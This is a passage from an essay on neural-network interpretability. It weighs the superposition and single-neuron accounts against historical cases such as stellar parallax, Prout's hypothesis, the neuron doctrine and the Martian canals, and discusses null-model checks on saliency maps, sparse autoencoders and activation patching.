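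In the harder test, a model used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Tigges and colleagues then used these simulated activations to repair the damage from switching the neuron off, and found that they repaired 73% of what could be repaired. The description "legal documents" would probably do badly on this test, because it doesn't indicate which words in the contract matter. But the result covers only strong activations, so the test could miss a second meaning among the weak ones.

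### How the superposition programme has responded to trouble

The programme's hard core is superposition, which relies on an idea of a feature that is hard to refute. *Toy Models of Superposition* tentatively defines features as properties that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing" (quoted in Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*). If a network has no neuron for some property, a supporter can always reply that the network wasn't large enough. It is also awkward to use clean neurons in very large models as evidence against the programme, because the definition leads us to expect them at some size.

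The best example of a search that could have counted against a theory is Gorton's search for missing curve detectors. If InceptionV1 spread features over several neurons, there should have been more curve features in the gaps between the known ones. This specific prediction could easily have failed, because the SAEs might have returned only copies of the known neurons. Instead, they found detectors in the gaps. Gorton tested features and neurons on synthetic curves, where the experimenter sets the orientation, so the result depends less on how someone interprets a set of photographs.

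The worst example is Olah's remark about unobservable dark matter, quoted in Hyperdimensional. He offered it as a worry about the limits of the method, and he may be right. As a defence of the theory, though, it would mean that every search had almost no chance of finding the missing features even if they existed, so no null result could count against them. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark improved on this by making the idea testable, and about half of the SAEs' error didn't fit it well.

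The programme has also had trouble with its dictionaries. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might also activate on text with no logical connection to religion. If a network has one true list of features, good maps of it should agree. Goodfire blames the tool, since SAEs look only for straight lines. The idea of curved features led to a prediction about interventions, which the experiments on days of the week confirmed, so the amendment counts as progressive rather than a mere excuse.

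Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a different change to the theory. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites results from a method for splitting up a network's weights, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. A higher count would have supported superposition in the MLPs.

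Her version rules out more than the original did, which makes it easier to test. But she limits it to networks near full capacity, so a supporter could dismiss a residual stream without superposition by arguing that the network had room to spare. To rule out that defense, someone would have to measure how full a network is without first assuming the answer.

### How the neuron programme has responded to trouble

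The hard core of the neuron programme is the claim that neurons are the network's own working parts. Its protective belt is Cammarata's list of ordinary reasons a neuron might look mixed.

One of those reasons, bad training, is much older than the October essay. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, from the original Circuits work, describes many units in the first layer as messy. It attributes this to poor training, because engineers built the network before adopting modern techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but it adds that "we have no way of knowing".

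In 2026 Cammarata tested a similar guess about the last layer by retraining the network with modern improvements. The neurons could have stayed mixed, but by his count nearly all of them became readable. This is the programme's best example of testing such a guess, though the evidence would be stronger if someone else had counted the neurons without knowing which network each came from.

Results from outside Goodfire also put the programme at risk. If networks spread each feature over many neurons, researchers should need far more neurons than SAE features to describe a computation. But Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons were just as sparse as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, where they could have lost their meaning but mostly kept it.

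The programme is weakest at explaining neurons that still seem to have several meanings. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. He adds in a footnote that in smaller samples, counting strong activations, about 97% are "non-arbitrary mixtures". A neuron with three meanings can pass this looser test if someone finds a connection between them. He is also somewhat against standardising the thresholds across neurons. He may be right that different neurons need different treatment, but without a fixed threshold it is hard to count any neuron as a failure.

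His correction to the cat-and-car neuron has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A pure V detector should not respond to a cat posed so that no V is visible, but the revised description allows such a response. The correction may well be true, but it removes one of the original claim's clearest predictions.

Recursive generalization could regain some testability because it predicts how a neuron acquires its meanings during training. Researchers could test this prediction severely by choosing in advance a measure of how close each new meaning is to the earlier ones, then checking whether the neuron's real history fits the prediction better than an invented history made from other neurons' meanings.

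By Lakatos's standard, the superposition programme did well between 2022 and 2024, when it led researchers to structures nobody had seen before. In 2026 the neuron programme has produced more of the surprising results, at least about MLPs, and Linsefors's amendment drops the superposition programme's claims about them. This is a good reason to pursue the neuron programme, but it is too soon to accept its broader claims, because the most favourable figures come from tests that weren't severe or from judgments by its own supporters.

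Both programmes assume that people can understand the methods a network learns for handling new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and none of these experiments tests it directly. If nobody could make sense of some part of a network, supporters of neurons would probably ask for better descriptions and supporters of superposition for better dictionaries. Maxwell complains that Lakatos lets scientists judge a hard core only by the success of the programme built on it. He wants them to state such assumptions openly and criticise them directly, including the ones that rival programmes share.

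## How earlier sciences treated structures they could not resolve

Lakatos and his critics argued from the history of science, where we can see how disputed theories turned out. Astronomers, chemists and anatomists have had to judge theories about structures their instruments could not show. It was often hard to tell at the time which of these theories were right.

### Stellar parallax

If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, because we see them from different sides of the orbit. Astronomers call this shift parallax. Copernicus, who proposed in 1543 that the Earth moves, could measure positions to about ten minutes of arc, or a sixth of a degree. He saw no shift and concluded that the stars were too far away to show one.

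Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the late sixteenth century, looked for stellar parallax much more carefully and also found none. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, puts his accuracy at just under a minute of arc, while Perryman (2012), in *The History of Astrometry*, gives about 20 seconds of arc (a third of a minute) by the 1590s. Even the nearest stars shift by only about one second, so Tycho would have missed the parallax at either accuracy. His null result was therefore very weak evidence against a moving Earth, though it did count against the stars being nearby.

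He had a better argument, which Huygens still called his "principal argument" a century later, according to *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023). To the naked eye, bright stars look like tiny discs, and Tycho measured a typical one at two minutes across. Let $\theta$ be a star's apparent width, $p$ its total shift over the year and $d$ its distance. For small angles, the star's real width $D$ is $\theta d$ and the width of the Earth's orbit $B$ is $pd$, so

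$$\frac{D}{B} = \frac{\theta d}{p d} = \frac{\theta}{p}$$

With $\theta$ at two arcminutes and $p$ at no more than one, the star had to be at least twice as wide as the Earth's orbit, or more than 400 times as wide as the Sun. If the Earth stood still, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, and at that distance the same star would be about 80% as wide as the Sun. The Copernican Christoph Rothmann replied that an infinite God could make stars as large as he liked, but this understandably did not persuade Tycho.

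Distance cancels out of the ratio, so the Copernicans could not solve the problem by assuming that the stars were further away. Better searches for parallax made it worse, because each failure to detect parallax lowered the largest possible $p$ and so required even bigger stars.

The objection still held with the early telescopes, because they made the stars' discs smaller but also ruled out smaller shifts in position. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) presents the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli as a careful observer. For his book of 1651, he covered his telescope's lens except for a small hole, which removed the rings of light around each star, and compared the remaining disc with a drawing of Jupiter. He had colleagues repeat the estimates, and their results agreed closely. He measured Sirius at 18 arcseconds across, which still implied that it was enormous if the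 Earth moved.

The telescopes produced the discs, whose sizes had nothing to do with the stars' real sizes. Light waves spread out as they pass through a telescope's opening, so even a point of light appears as a small disc. A larger opening gives a smaller disc, so observers with different openings should have measured different sizes for Sirius. Riccioli's team adjusted their openings until the rings disappeared, which largely removed a difference that could have shown them their mistake. Their agreement was good evidence that they had measured the discs carefully, but not that the discs showed the stars' real sizes.

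Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and noticed that the stars vanished all at once. The Moon moves across the sky by about half an arcsecond per second, so a real disc five arcseconds wide should have taken about ten seconds to disappear. By the early eighteenth century, some astronomers accepted that the discs they saw through telescopes were an illusion, although George Airy did not fully explain them until 1835. According to *On the telescopic disks of stars* (2010), astronomers were slow to accept his theory because it seemed to conflict with their observation that brighter stars have larger discs, when it actually explained that observation.

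Most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before anyone measured a parallax. Newton's mechanics explained the planets' orbits. In 1729 James Bradley, who had been looking for parallax, announced that he had found a different yearly shift in the stars' positions. This shift occurs because the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive, much as rain seems to slant towards someone walking through it. It was direct evidence that the Earth moves, and its size does not depend on how far away the stars are.

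Friedrich Bessel measured a convincing parallax for the star 61 Cygni in 1838. He got 0.314 arcseconds, and the modern value is 0.286. Astronomers had reason to be suspicious, since Robert Hooke had claimed a parallax of about 30 arcseconds for another star in 1674, and that claim and several later ones had failed. Perryman says Bessel convinced them because his measurements followed the yearly pattern that theory predicted.

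More data did not always make a measurement more accurate. In 1837, Bessel's rival Wilhelm Struve announced a parallax of 0.125 seconds for Vega, close to the true value of 0.130. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, found that the agreement was luck. Struve had measured both the distance and the direction from Vega to a background star. The distances alone gave 0.252 and the directions gave an impossible negative value, −0.225, but the errors mostly cancelled when he combined them. After making more observations, he used only the distances and published 0.261, twice the true value. Reid and Menten suspect that seasonal temperature changes affected his distance measurements, and more observations through the same seasons would not have removed that error.

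### Prout's hypothesis

In 1815 and 1816, the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are clusters of hydrogen atoms. If so, every atom's weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many elements fitted well enough, but chlorine weighed about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen, and better measurements did not bring the figure closer to a whole number.

The prediction also depended on an assumption from John Dalton's atomic theory, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Without it, chlorine could be a mixture of atoms with different whole-number weights. Chemists kept Dalton's assumption and dropped Prout's theory. Francis Aston, the physicist who later did most to show they were wrong, defended their decision in *Isotopes* (Aston, 1922), calling it "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact". Atoms that differed in weight but behaved identically seemed implausible,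 and chemists could do little with the idea because no chemical method could separate such atoms.

The chemists' instruments could not resolve the question, however precise they became. Even a small sample contains an enormous number of atoms, so weighing it gives only an average. Chlorine is about 75.8% atoms of weight 35 and 24.2% atoms of weight 37:

$$0.758 \times 35 + 0.242 \times 37 \approx 35.48$$

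Chlorine has two kinds of atom, with weights slightly below 35 and 37, and its measured atomic weight of 35.45 is their weighted average. Measuring that average to more decimal places would not have shown that there were two kinds of atom. Aston says that students who saw the official tables naturally confused "atomic weights" with "weights of atoms".

Opponents of Prout's theory also could not explain why so many atomic weights were close to whole numbers. On modern values, 14 of the 18 elements from helium to calcium, excluding carbon, which sets the scale, have atomic weights within 0.1 of a whole number. If the weights fell at random, about four would, and the chance of 14 or more would be less than one in four million. Chlorine was good evidence against Prout's theory combined with Dalton's assumption, but so many near-whole numbers were a good reason to suspect that part of the theory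 was right. Lakatos used Prout's theory as an example of a programme worth protecting.

In 1886, William Crookes suggested that atoms of the same element could differ in weight, so that some calcium atoms might weigh 39 or 41 instead of 40. He then separated what he took to be the element yttrium into parts that glowed in different colours, and he offered these as examples of such variation. Better chemistry showed that he had separated a mixture of ordinary elements. Chemists dropped his theory because this evidence was wrong, even though its central idea was correct.

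From 1906, chemists found substances that differed in their radioactivity but that no chemical process could separate. In 1913, Frederick Soddy named such variants of an element isotopes. Meanwhile, J. J. Thomson and Aston had sent beams of charged neon atoms through electric and magnetic fields and found two weights, 20 and 22. In 1919, Aston built the mass spectrograph, which used the same principle to sort atoms by mass much more accurately, and he went on to find isotopes of many elements.

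Prout's whole numbers returned, but his picture of the atom had to be revised. Atoms are built from protons and neutrons instead of hydrogen atoms, and they weigh slightly less than those parts would separately. An element's identity depends on its number of protons, so its atoms can differ in weight, and chemists had to give up Dalton's assumption that they all weigh the same.

### Nerve cells under the microscope

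By the middle of the nineteenth century, biologists accepted that plants and animals consist of separate cells, but many thought the nervous system was an exception whose fibres fused into a continuous network. Joseph von Gerlach saw a fine mesh of fibres when he stained brain tissue with carmine and gold chloride. According to *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research*, other scientists readily accepted the network theory because no evidence ruled it out. It also offered a simple account of how signals travel, at a time when nobody knew that one nerve cell can signal to another by releasing a chemical.

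The stains of the time showed cell bodies and the thickest parts of their branches, but not where the thin branches ended. Camillo Golgi's "black reaction" of 1873 colours only a few cells in a piece of tissue but often colours those completely, so an anatomist can follow a single cell's branches through the tangle. Santiago Ramón y Cajal later said that his first sight of the brain under this stain was as sharp as an ink drawing. "A look was enough," he wrote, in a passage that *Circuits and Synapses* quotes.

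*Cajal's legacy in the digital era* recounts that Golgi thought the short branches of nerve cells, called dendrites, ended freely, but that the branches of axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from the cell, joined into one network. Cajal used the same method as Golgi and argued from 1888 that nerve cells were separate. The two still disagreed when they shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Hans Held, who also supported the network theory, discovered one of the largest contacts between nerve cells in the brain, which physiologists now use to study how separate cells communicate.

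A light microscope cannot separate details much closer together than about 200 nanometres, and the gap between two nerve cells at a typical synapse (the contact where one signals to the other) is about 20 nanometres. Touching cells and fused cells therefore looked the same. The stain had made branches much easier to follow, but it could not show whether there was a gap where a branch ended.

Most anatomists accepted that nerve cells are separate decades before anyone could see the gap between them. They had indirect evidence from watching the cells develop and degenerate. A nerve cell grows its fibre outward from its cell body, and when a cell dies the damage often stops at its boundary, which would be surprising if the fibres were continuous. In the 1950s, electron microscopes showed membranes on both sides of the synapse with a gap between them.

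Golgi's picture was rejected, but it was not entirely wrong. Physiologists soon found that some nerve cells pass electric current directly to their neighbours, and later work showed that the current flows through channels that connect the cells. The cells are still separate, but signals at these contacts do not cross an open gap.

### The canals of Mars

In 1877, Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight dark lines on Mars, which he called *canali*, Italian for channels or canals. Percival Lowell, who founded an observatory in Arizona in 1894, mapped hundreds of them and argued that a Martian civilisation had dug canals to carry water from the polar ice. If he was right, a better telescope should have shown the same lines more clearly.

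The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly $1.22\lambda/D$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of light and $D$ is now the width of the telescope's opening. For Schiaparelli's 22-centimetre telescope, this is about 0.6 seconds of arc. Mars is about 25 seconds of arc across at its closest, so he could not separate details less than about 170 kilometres apart, and the Earth's atmosphere usually made the resolution worse. At that resolution, an uneven row of dark patches can easily look like a line.

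In 1903, the astronomer Edward Maunder and his colleague J. E. Evans tested whether the canals reported on Mars could be an illusion. They had schoolboys in Greenwich copy pictures of Mars that contained irregular markings but no canals. Many of the boys who sat at a middling distance drew straight lines. The experiment showed that people could see canals that weren't there, though it did not prove that Mars had none.

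Eugène Antoniadi, who had once drawn canals himself, looked at Mars in 1909 through an 83-centimetre telescope near Paris. In moments of very steady air, the lines broke up into irregular spots and shading. Lowell replied, correctly, that air turbulence can spoil the view through a large telescope more than through a small one. But Antoniadi saw the canals disappear when the air was steady, which is when they should have been clearest. Some people went on believing in the canals for decades. In 1965, close-up photographs from the Mariner 4 spacecraft showed craters and no canals.

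### Cells for single concepts in the brain

Once anatomists had accepted that nerve cells were separate, neuroscientists began to ask what each cell represents. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea that single cells stand for meaningful things back to Cajal. From the 1950s, researchers found cells in the visual system that responded to particular stimuli, such as dots or lines at one angle. In 1967, the Polish neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, each of which would recognise one familiar thing, such as a face. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed a less extreme version, in which each perception depended on a fairly small number of highly selective cells.

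An electrode records from one or a handful of the brain's billions of cells, usually for no more than a few hours. Suppose a person knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and a cell responds to exactly one of them. An experimenter who shows pictures of 100 of them has a 1% chance of including the right one. Failing to find such cells was therefore very weak evidence that they didn't exist.

Neuroscientists had other reasons to look beyond single cells. Losing one cell should not make someone forget a face, and there are far too many possible combinations of objects for each to have its own cell. Researchers also found that in the part of the brain that controls movement, each cell responds to a wide range of arm directions, but the combined activity of many cells gives the direction precisely. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every cell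 with a clear preference and could still tell what an animal was doing from the remaining cells. By the 1990s, many neuroscientists were studying these population codes, in which the pattern across many cells carries the information.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported something close to what Konorski had predicted. They recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One cell responded to different photographs of Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to photographs of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Researchers later found a similar neuron for Spider-Man in CLIP.

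But there must be many cells for each concept, because an electrode would almost never hit the only cell in the brain that responded to Aniston. Each cell probably also responds to several things. More than a tenth of the recorded cells responded to at least one of the roughly 100 pictures in a session, well above the 1% in the example. The choice of pictures could explain part of the difference, because the researchers favoured people and places that the patients knew well. The Aniston cell later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

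No single experiment has settled this case. Klindt and colleagues say that the single-cell picture stayed dominant in research on the senses even as attention moved to population codes. They also applied their method to three sets of recordings from the visual system and found combinations of cells that were easier to interpret than individual cells. Hu and colleagues think the field advanced by asking separately what a cell responds to, how a population arranges its information and what later cells read from it. These questions can have different answers, and each needs its own evidence.

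### When a sharper instrument helped

Bessel and Antoniadi succeeded with better telescopes because they were trying to see something that earlier instruments had blurred. Riccioli and the chemists who weighed chlorine also improved their measurements, but greater precision could not correct their mistakes. Riccioli had treated the disc as the body of the star, and the chemists had treated an average as the weight of each atom.

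An interpretability researcher can make the same kind of mistake by improving an SAE's reconstruction scores when its dictionary entries are not the network's own features. It makes sense to ask what a measurement represents before spending years improving it.

New kinds of evidence helped in several of the cases because they did not share the old method's weakness. Horrocks timed how quickly stars disappeared behind the Moon instead of judging their width. The mass spectrograph separated atoms that chemists could only weigh together, and the electron microscope was not limited by the wavelength of visible light. For a neuron, an intervention or a record of how it changed during training can help in a similar way, since neither depends entirely on how someone interprets the examples that activate it most strongly. Scientists can still disagree about what a new method shows, as Golgi and Cajal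 did when they drew opposite conclusions from Golgi's new stain.

### What came back, and what stayed dead

The successful theories were partly wrong in their original form, but part of each survived that its opponents had denied. Copernicus was right about the Earth's motion but still thought the planets moved in combinations of circles. Prout correctly expected whole numbers but was wrong about hydrogen. Konorski's idea was revived in a form with many cells for each concept and several concepts for each cell.

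The 2026 revival of the neuron picture could therefore survive in a revised form even if some neurons have more than one meaning. Its technical paper already allows for neurons with several functions. But a defender can't count every such revision as a vindication of the original theory. The chemists who rejected Prout's original theory were right that chlorine atoms are not clusters of 35.5 hydrogen atoms.

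People who supported failed theories also blamed their instruments. Lowell blamed the air and the Copernicans blamed the distance to the stars, and both limits were real. The Copernicans had a better case because their theory explained other things, above all why planets sometimes seem to move backwards against the stars. Prout's supporters could point to the many atomic weights close to whole numbers. Lowell's canals explained little apart from the drawings that had suggested them, and when the drawings changed, the canals explained almost nothing.

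This suggests a rough test that researchers can use before they know the outcome. A theory deserves more patience after a failed search if it still explains a pattern that its rivals can't. For the single-neuron theory, the best candidate for such a pattern is that many connections between labelled neurons in InceptionV1 made sense, even though other neurons stayed unreadable. For superposition, the best candidate is that a dictionary can find a direction for Arabic script that matches no single neuron. Lowell's theory had lost all its evidence, but neither of these has, so the test gives researchers a reason to keep working on both.

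### Why the remembered cases mislead

Researchers can cite Prout to argue for keeping a theory or Lowell to argue for dropping it, but we can't learn from either example how often people are right to wait. Suppose scientists abandoned 100 theories because the evidence looked bad, and five turned out to be correct. If histories describe all five of those but only five of the other 95, half of the abandoned theories that a reader hears about will have been correct, compared with one in twenty of all those abandoned.

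The history of isotopes shows how this selection happens. Hughes (2009), in *Making isotopes matter*, argues that Aston's book gave isotopes a history that began with Prout, and that the Nobel Prizes for Aston and Soddy then made the discovery look like the natural end of a century-old problem. In 1913, however, Aston thought that the heavier part of neon was a new element. He called it "meta-neon", apparently after an element in *Occult Chemistry*, a book by two theosophists. In 1919 he was surprised to find isotopes in so many elements with his instrument, and Hughes says that Aston took his explanation of them largely from others. Soddy complained in 1936 that people easily mistake what looks obvious after a discovery for what was obvious before it.

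Historical cases can still show that something is possible, such as careful observers agreeing on a false measurement, and how it happened. But we can't use them to estimate how likely a theory now in trouble is to recover. That would require a list of theories drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, including the many that nobody now remembers.

### Physical limits and exact readings

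Tycho's eyes could not distinguish angles much smaller than a minute of arc, and the turbulent atmosphere blurred later astronomers' view. Chemists could not weigh single atoms, and anatomists could not see a gap much narrower than the wavelength of light. All of them had good reason to think that a better instrument might show them something new. Researchers studying a network with open weights already have its exact numbers, so more precise measurements will not show them whether a neuron has one meaning or two.

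Prout's and Golgi's cases are closer to the present dispute than Tycho's, because the chemists misunderstood what their excellent measurements measured, and Golgi and Cajal disagreed about slides that both could see. Konorski's theory is the closest in subject, but it was hard to test largely because neuroscientists could record only a few cells and show a few pictures. A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network on billions of words, so a failed search there can be much better evidence than a failed search through a brain, if the researcher knows what to look for.

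A researcher studying a neural network can switch off a neuron or retrain the network with more neurons, whereas Bessel could not move 61 Cygni to see whether its parallax changed. Being able to run such experiments makes it harder to justify waiting two centuries for an answer.

Astronomers and chemists could improve their instruments while the stars and atoms they studied stayed the same. Chlorine in 1919 had the same isotopes as chlorine in Prout's day. But engineers change the design of neural networks every few years, and Cammarata's own results suggest that an older design made InceptionV1's last layer harder to read. Even if researchers were right in 2020 to call that layer's neurons mixed, the same claim could be wrong about a network trained in 2026.

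## Whether the instruments create the structure they report

When Maunder and Evans had schoolboys copy pictures of Mars that contained no canals, many of the boys drew straight lines anyway. Those pictures were a null model, a comparison case known to lack the structure researchers are looking for. If an instrument reports the structure even there, some of what it reports elsewhere may be an artefact of the instrument. Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights as a null model because it has learned nothing.

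Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on such false positives. With $p$ again the theory's probability before the search, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, its probability after a positive result is

$$P(T \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a structure exists, and her tool has a sensitivity of 90%. If the tool's false positive rate is 10%, a finding raises her confidence to 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. If the rate is 80%, the same finding raises it only to 0.45/0.85, or 0.53. Even perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 0.56 in the second case, so she has to find out how often the tool reports structure that isn't there.

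### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

Researchers studying image classifiers faced this problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly contributed most to a network's answer. A convincing map of a bird photograph shows the bird's outline. But so does an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps for a later relative of InceptionV1 with the output of an edge detector and found that they looked alike.

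"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests for saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an input most affect a network's output. The first compares a trained network's maps with those from a network of the same design with random weights. The second compares them with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, which cannot learn the real relationship between inputs and labels. If the maps explain what the trained network has learned, they should differ in both comparisons.

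*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave much the same map whether the network had been trained on real labels or shuffled ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed, although both had done well on other measures of quality.

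The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a gradual version of the first test, which randomises the last layer and then works back towards the input. Maps based on the plain gradient (how much the answer changes when a pixel changes slightly) changed a great deal. Maps that multiply the gradient by the image kept the bird's outline throughout. The multiplication puts the picture back into the map even when the gradient is noise.

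These tests became a common check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomised a network layer by layer to show that its method's maps changed. But failing the original tests is weaker evidence against a method than it had seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In its modified test, each image contained two objects, and one network learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, and its maps differed from those of a random network. It may have failed the original tests because a picture of one prominent object gives even a random network little else to outline.

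### Sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the trained version, on a copy from before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE and use the descriptions to judge which words activated them.

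In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the reconstruction measures were often similar. But the scores fell to about chance in a control that kept the trained weights and gave each word a new list of random numbers each time it appeared. The scoring method therefore works much better for ruling out noise than for ruling out a network that receives ordinary text but has learned nothing from it.

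Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of features, mostly zeros, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer that multiplies $x$ by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The first explanation is that the few features active in the input stay active in a random network, but in new directions. A rare word such as "serendipitous" could therefore have its own direction in a random network that has not learned what the word means. The second explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. In small experiments, a random two-layer network produced fairly sparse outputs even when its input was noise. The team found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

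If the first is right, the SAE describes the activations correctly, since they are sums of a few features, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned those features. A high description score from the largest Pythia model is almost no evidence that it had, because $s$ and $f$ are about equal.

Heap and colleagues write that some SAE features in trained models clearly arise from learned computation, and they found a difference between trained and random networks that the description scores had missed. In random networks, features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passes an informal version of this test, because we would not expect a random network to connect the bridge's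 name in different languages with pictures of it.

Other comparisons with random networks have also favoured SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the scores distinguished the trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap between trained and random models was also larger for the small Pythia models than for the large ones, so the one-layer result still stands but offers little reassurance about SAEs on bigger models. In another study that Heap and colleagues cite, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not stand out in the input as a rare word does, in which case a random network couldn't simply pass them along.

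### Dictionaries with random parts

Another kind of null model randomises parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and restricted what some of them could learn. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions were random and fixed, and the SAE learned only when to use them. In the "frozen encoder" version, the rule for which activations switch on each entry was random and fixed, and the SAE learned only the thresholds and the directions. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the directions started at random and could move only while their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

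The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as normal ones. In one comparison their descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and in another they explained 79% of the variance, against 85%. They were also about as good for editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken there.

However, a soft-frozen decoder is not very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37°. At that limit, it can be

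$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it that training prefers. The result overlaps with $u$ by 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of this size (2,304 dimensions) typically overlap by about 0.02. The SAE has plenty of room to learn, so its good scores don't show that random directions would have been enough.

The fully frozen versions, which are fairer null models, did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing facts, where normal SAEs scored about 0.73. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's entries had description scores above 0.7. But in one setting, the frozen decoder's best single entry for detecting a concept such as a writer's profession matched the normal SAE's at 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will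 match a concept by chance. A researcher who reports one good entry should therefore also report the score of the best entry in a random dictionary of the same size.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs in general. Their synthetic test supports this more limited conclusion. They placed 3,200 known features, most of them rare, in a 100-dimensional space. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, but TopK, which limits how many entries can be active on each input, recovered 43%.

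The difference was even greater when they made every feature equally common. TopK then recovered 99.9% of the features, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE has so many directions to choose from in a small space that it can approximate an activation fairly well using the wrong ones. The 9% recovery rate used earlier to estimate sensitivity therefore depends on the design and settings, and a failed search with TopK could deserve more weight.

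### An intervention through a dormant path

Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that interventions, though they seem safer than descriptions, can also create the effects they appear to discover.

Their argument concerns a selective form of activation patching. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations for the earlier sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Ordinary patching replaces all of $x_B$ with $x_A$. The selective version replaces only the part that lies along one direction $v$, of length one:

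$$x' = x_B + \big((x_A - x_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

If intervening along $v$ changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris, $v$ seems to be the direction the model uses for the city. Researchers often find $v$ by training it to produce the largest possible change, but this search can go wrong.

Suppose one neuron is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later part of the network uses it. A second neuron, the dormant path, is 0 for both, so it normally contributes nothing, but it would push the answer towards Paris if it became positive. Neither neuron helps the network tell the two cities apart.

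We can now patch along the direction halfway between the neurons, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two activations is $(2, 0)$, and its component along $v$ is $(1, 1)$. Adding that to the Colosseum's $(-1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$, so the second neuron is now active and the answer moves towards Paris. This happens even though the second neuron carried no information and the first has no effect on the answer. Patching both neurons completely would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. This mismatch is a useful warning sign, because part of an activation should not normally have an effect that the whole lacks.

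Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's team had found in practice to how the team trained and evaluated its directions, though they thought the examples had helped the field.

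A second pair of neurons shows how a reasonable explanation could meet the definition. Suppose the first neuron is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, the second has the opposite values, and the output depends on their sum. The sum is always zero, so patching both neurons has no effect, but patching the first alone does. It seems fair to say that both neurons represent the city and their effects cancel. A researcher would want to know this, since removing one neuron would expose the effect of the other.

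The two examples are mathematically the same apart from scale, since rotating the axes of the first by 45° produces the second. The patch looks like an illusion if the natural units are the direction that carries the information and the direction that affects the output, but like a discovery if they are the two neurons that cancel. An intervention therefore can't always settle which units are natural, because its interpretation may depend on which ones are. The non-linear step inside an MLP is a reason to prefer neurons there, but the residual stream has no such step.

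### A suitable comparison for each instrument

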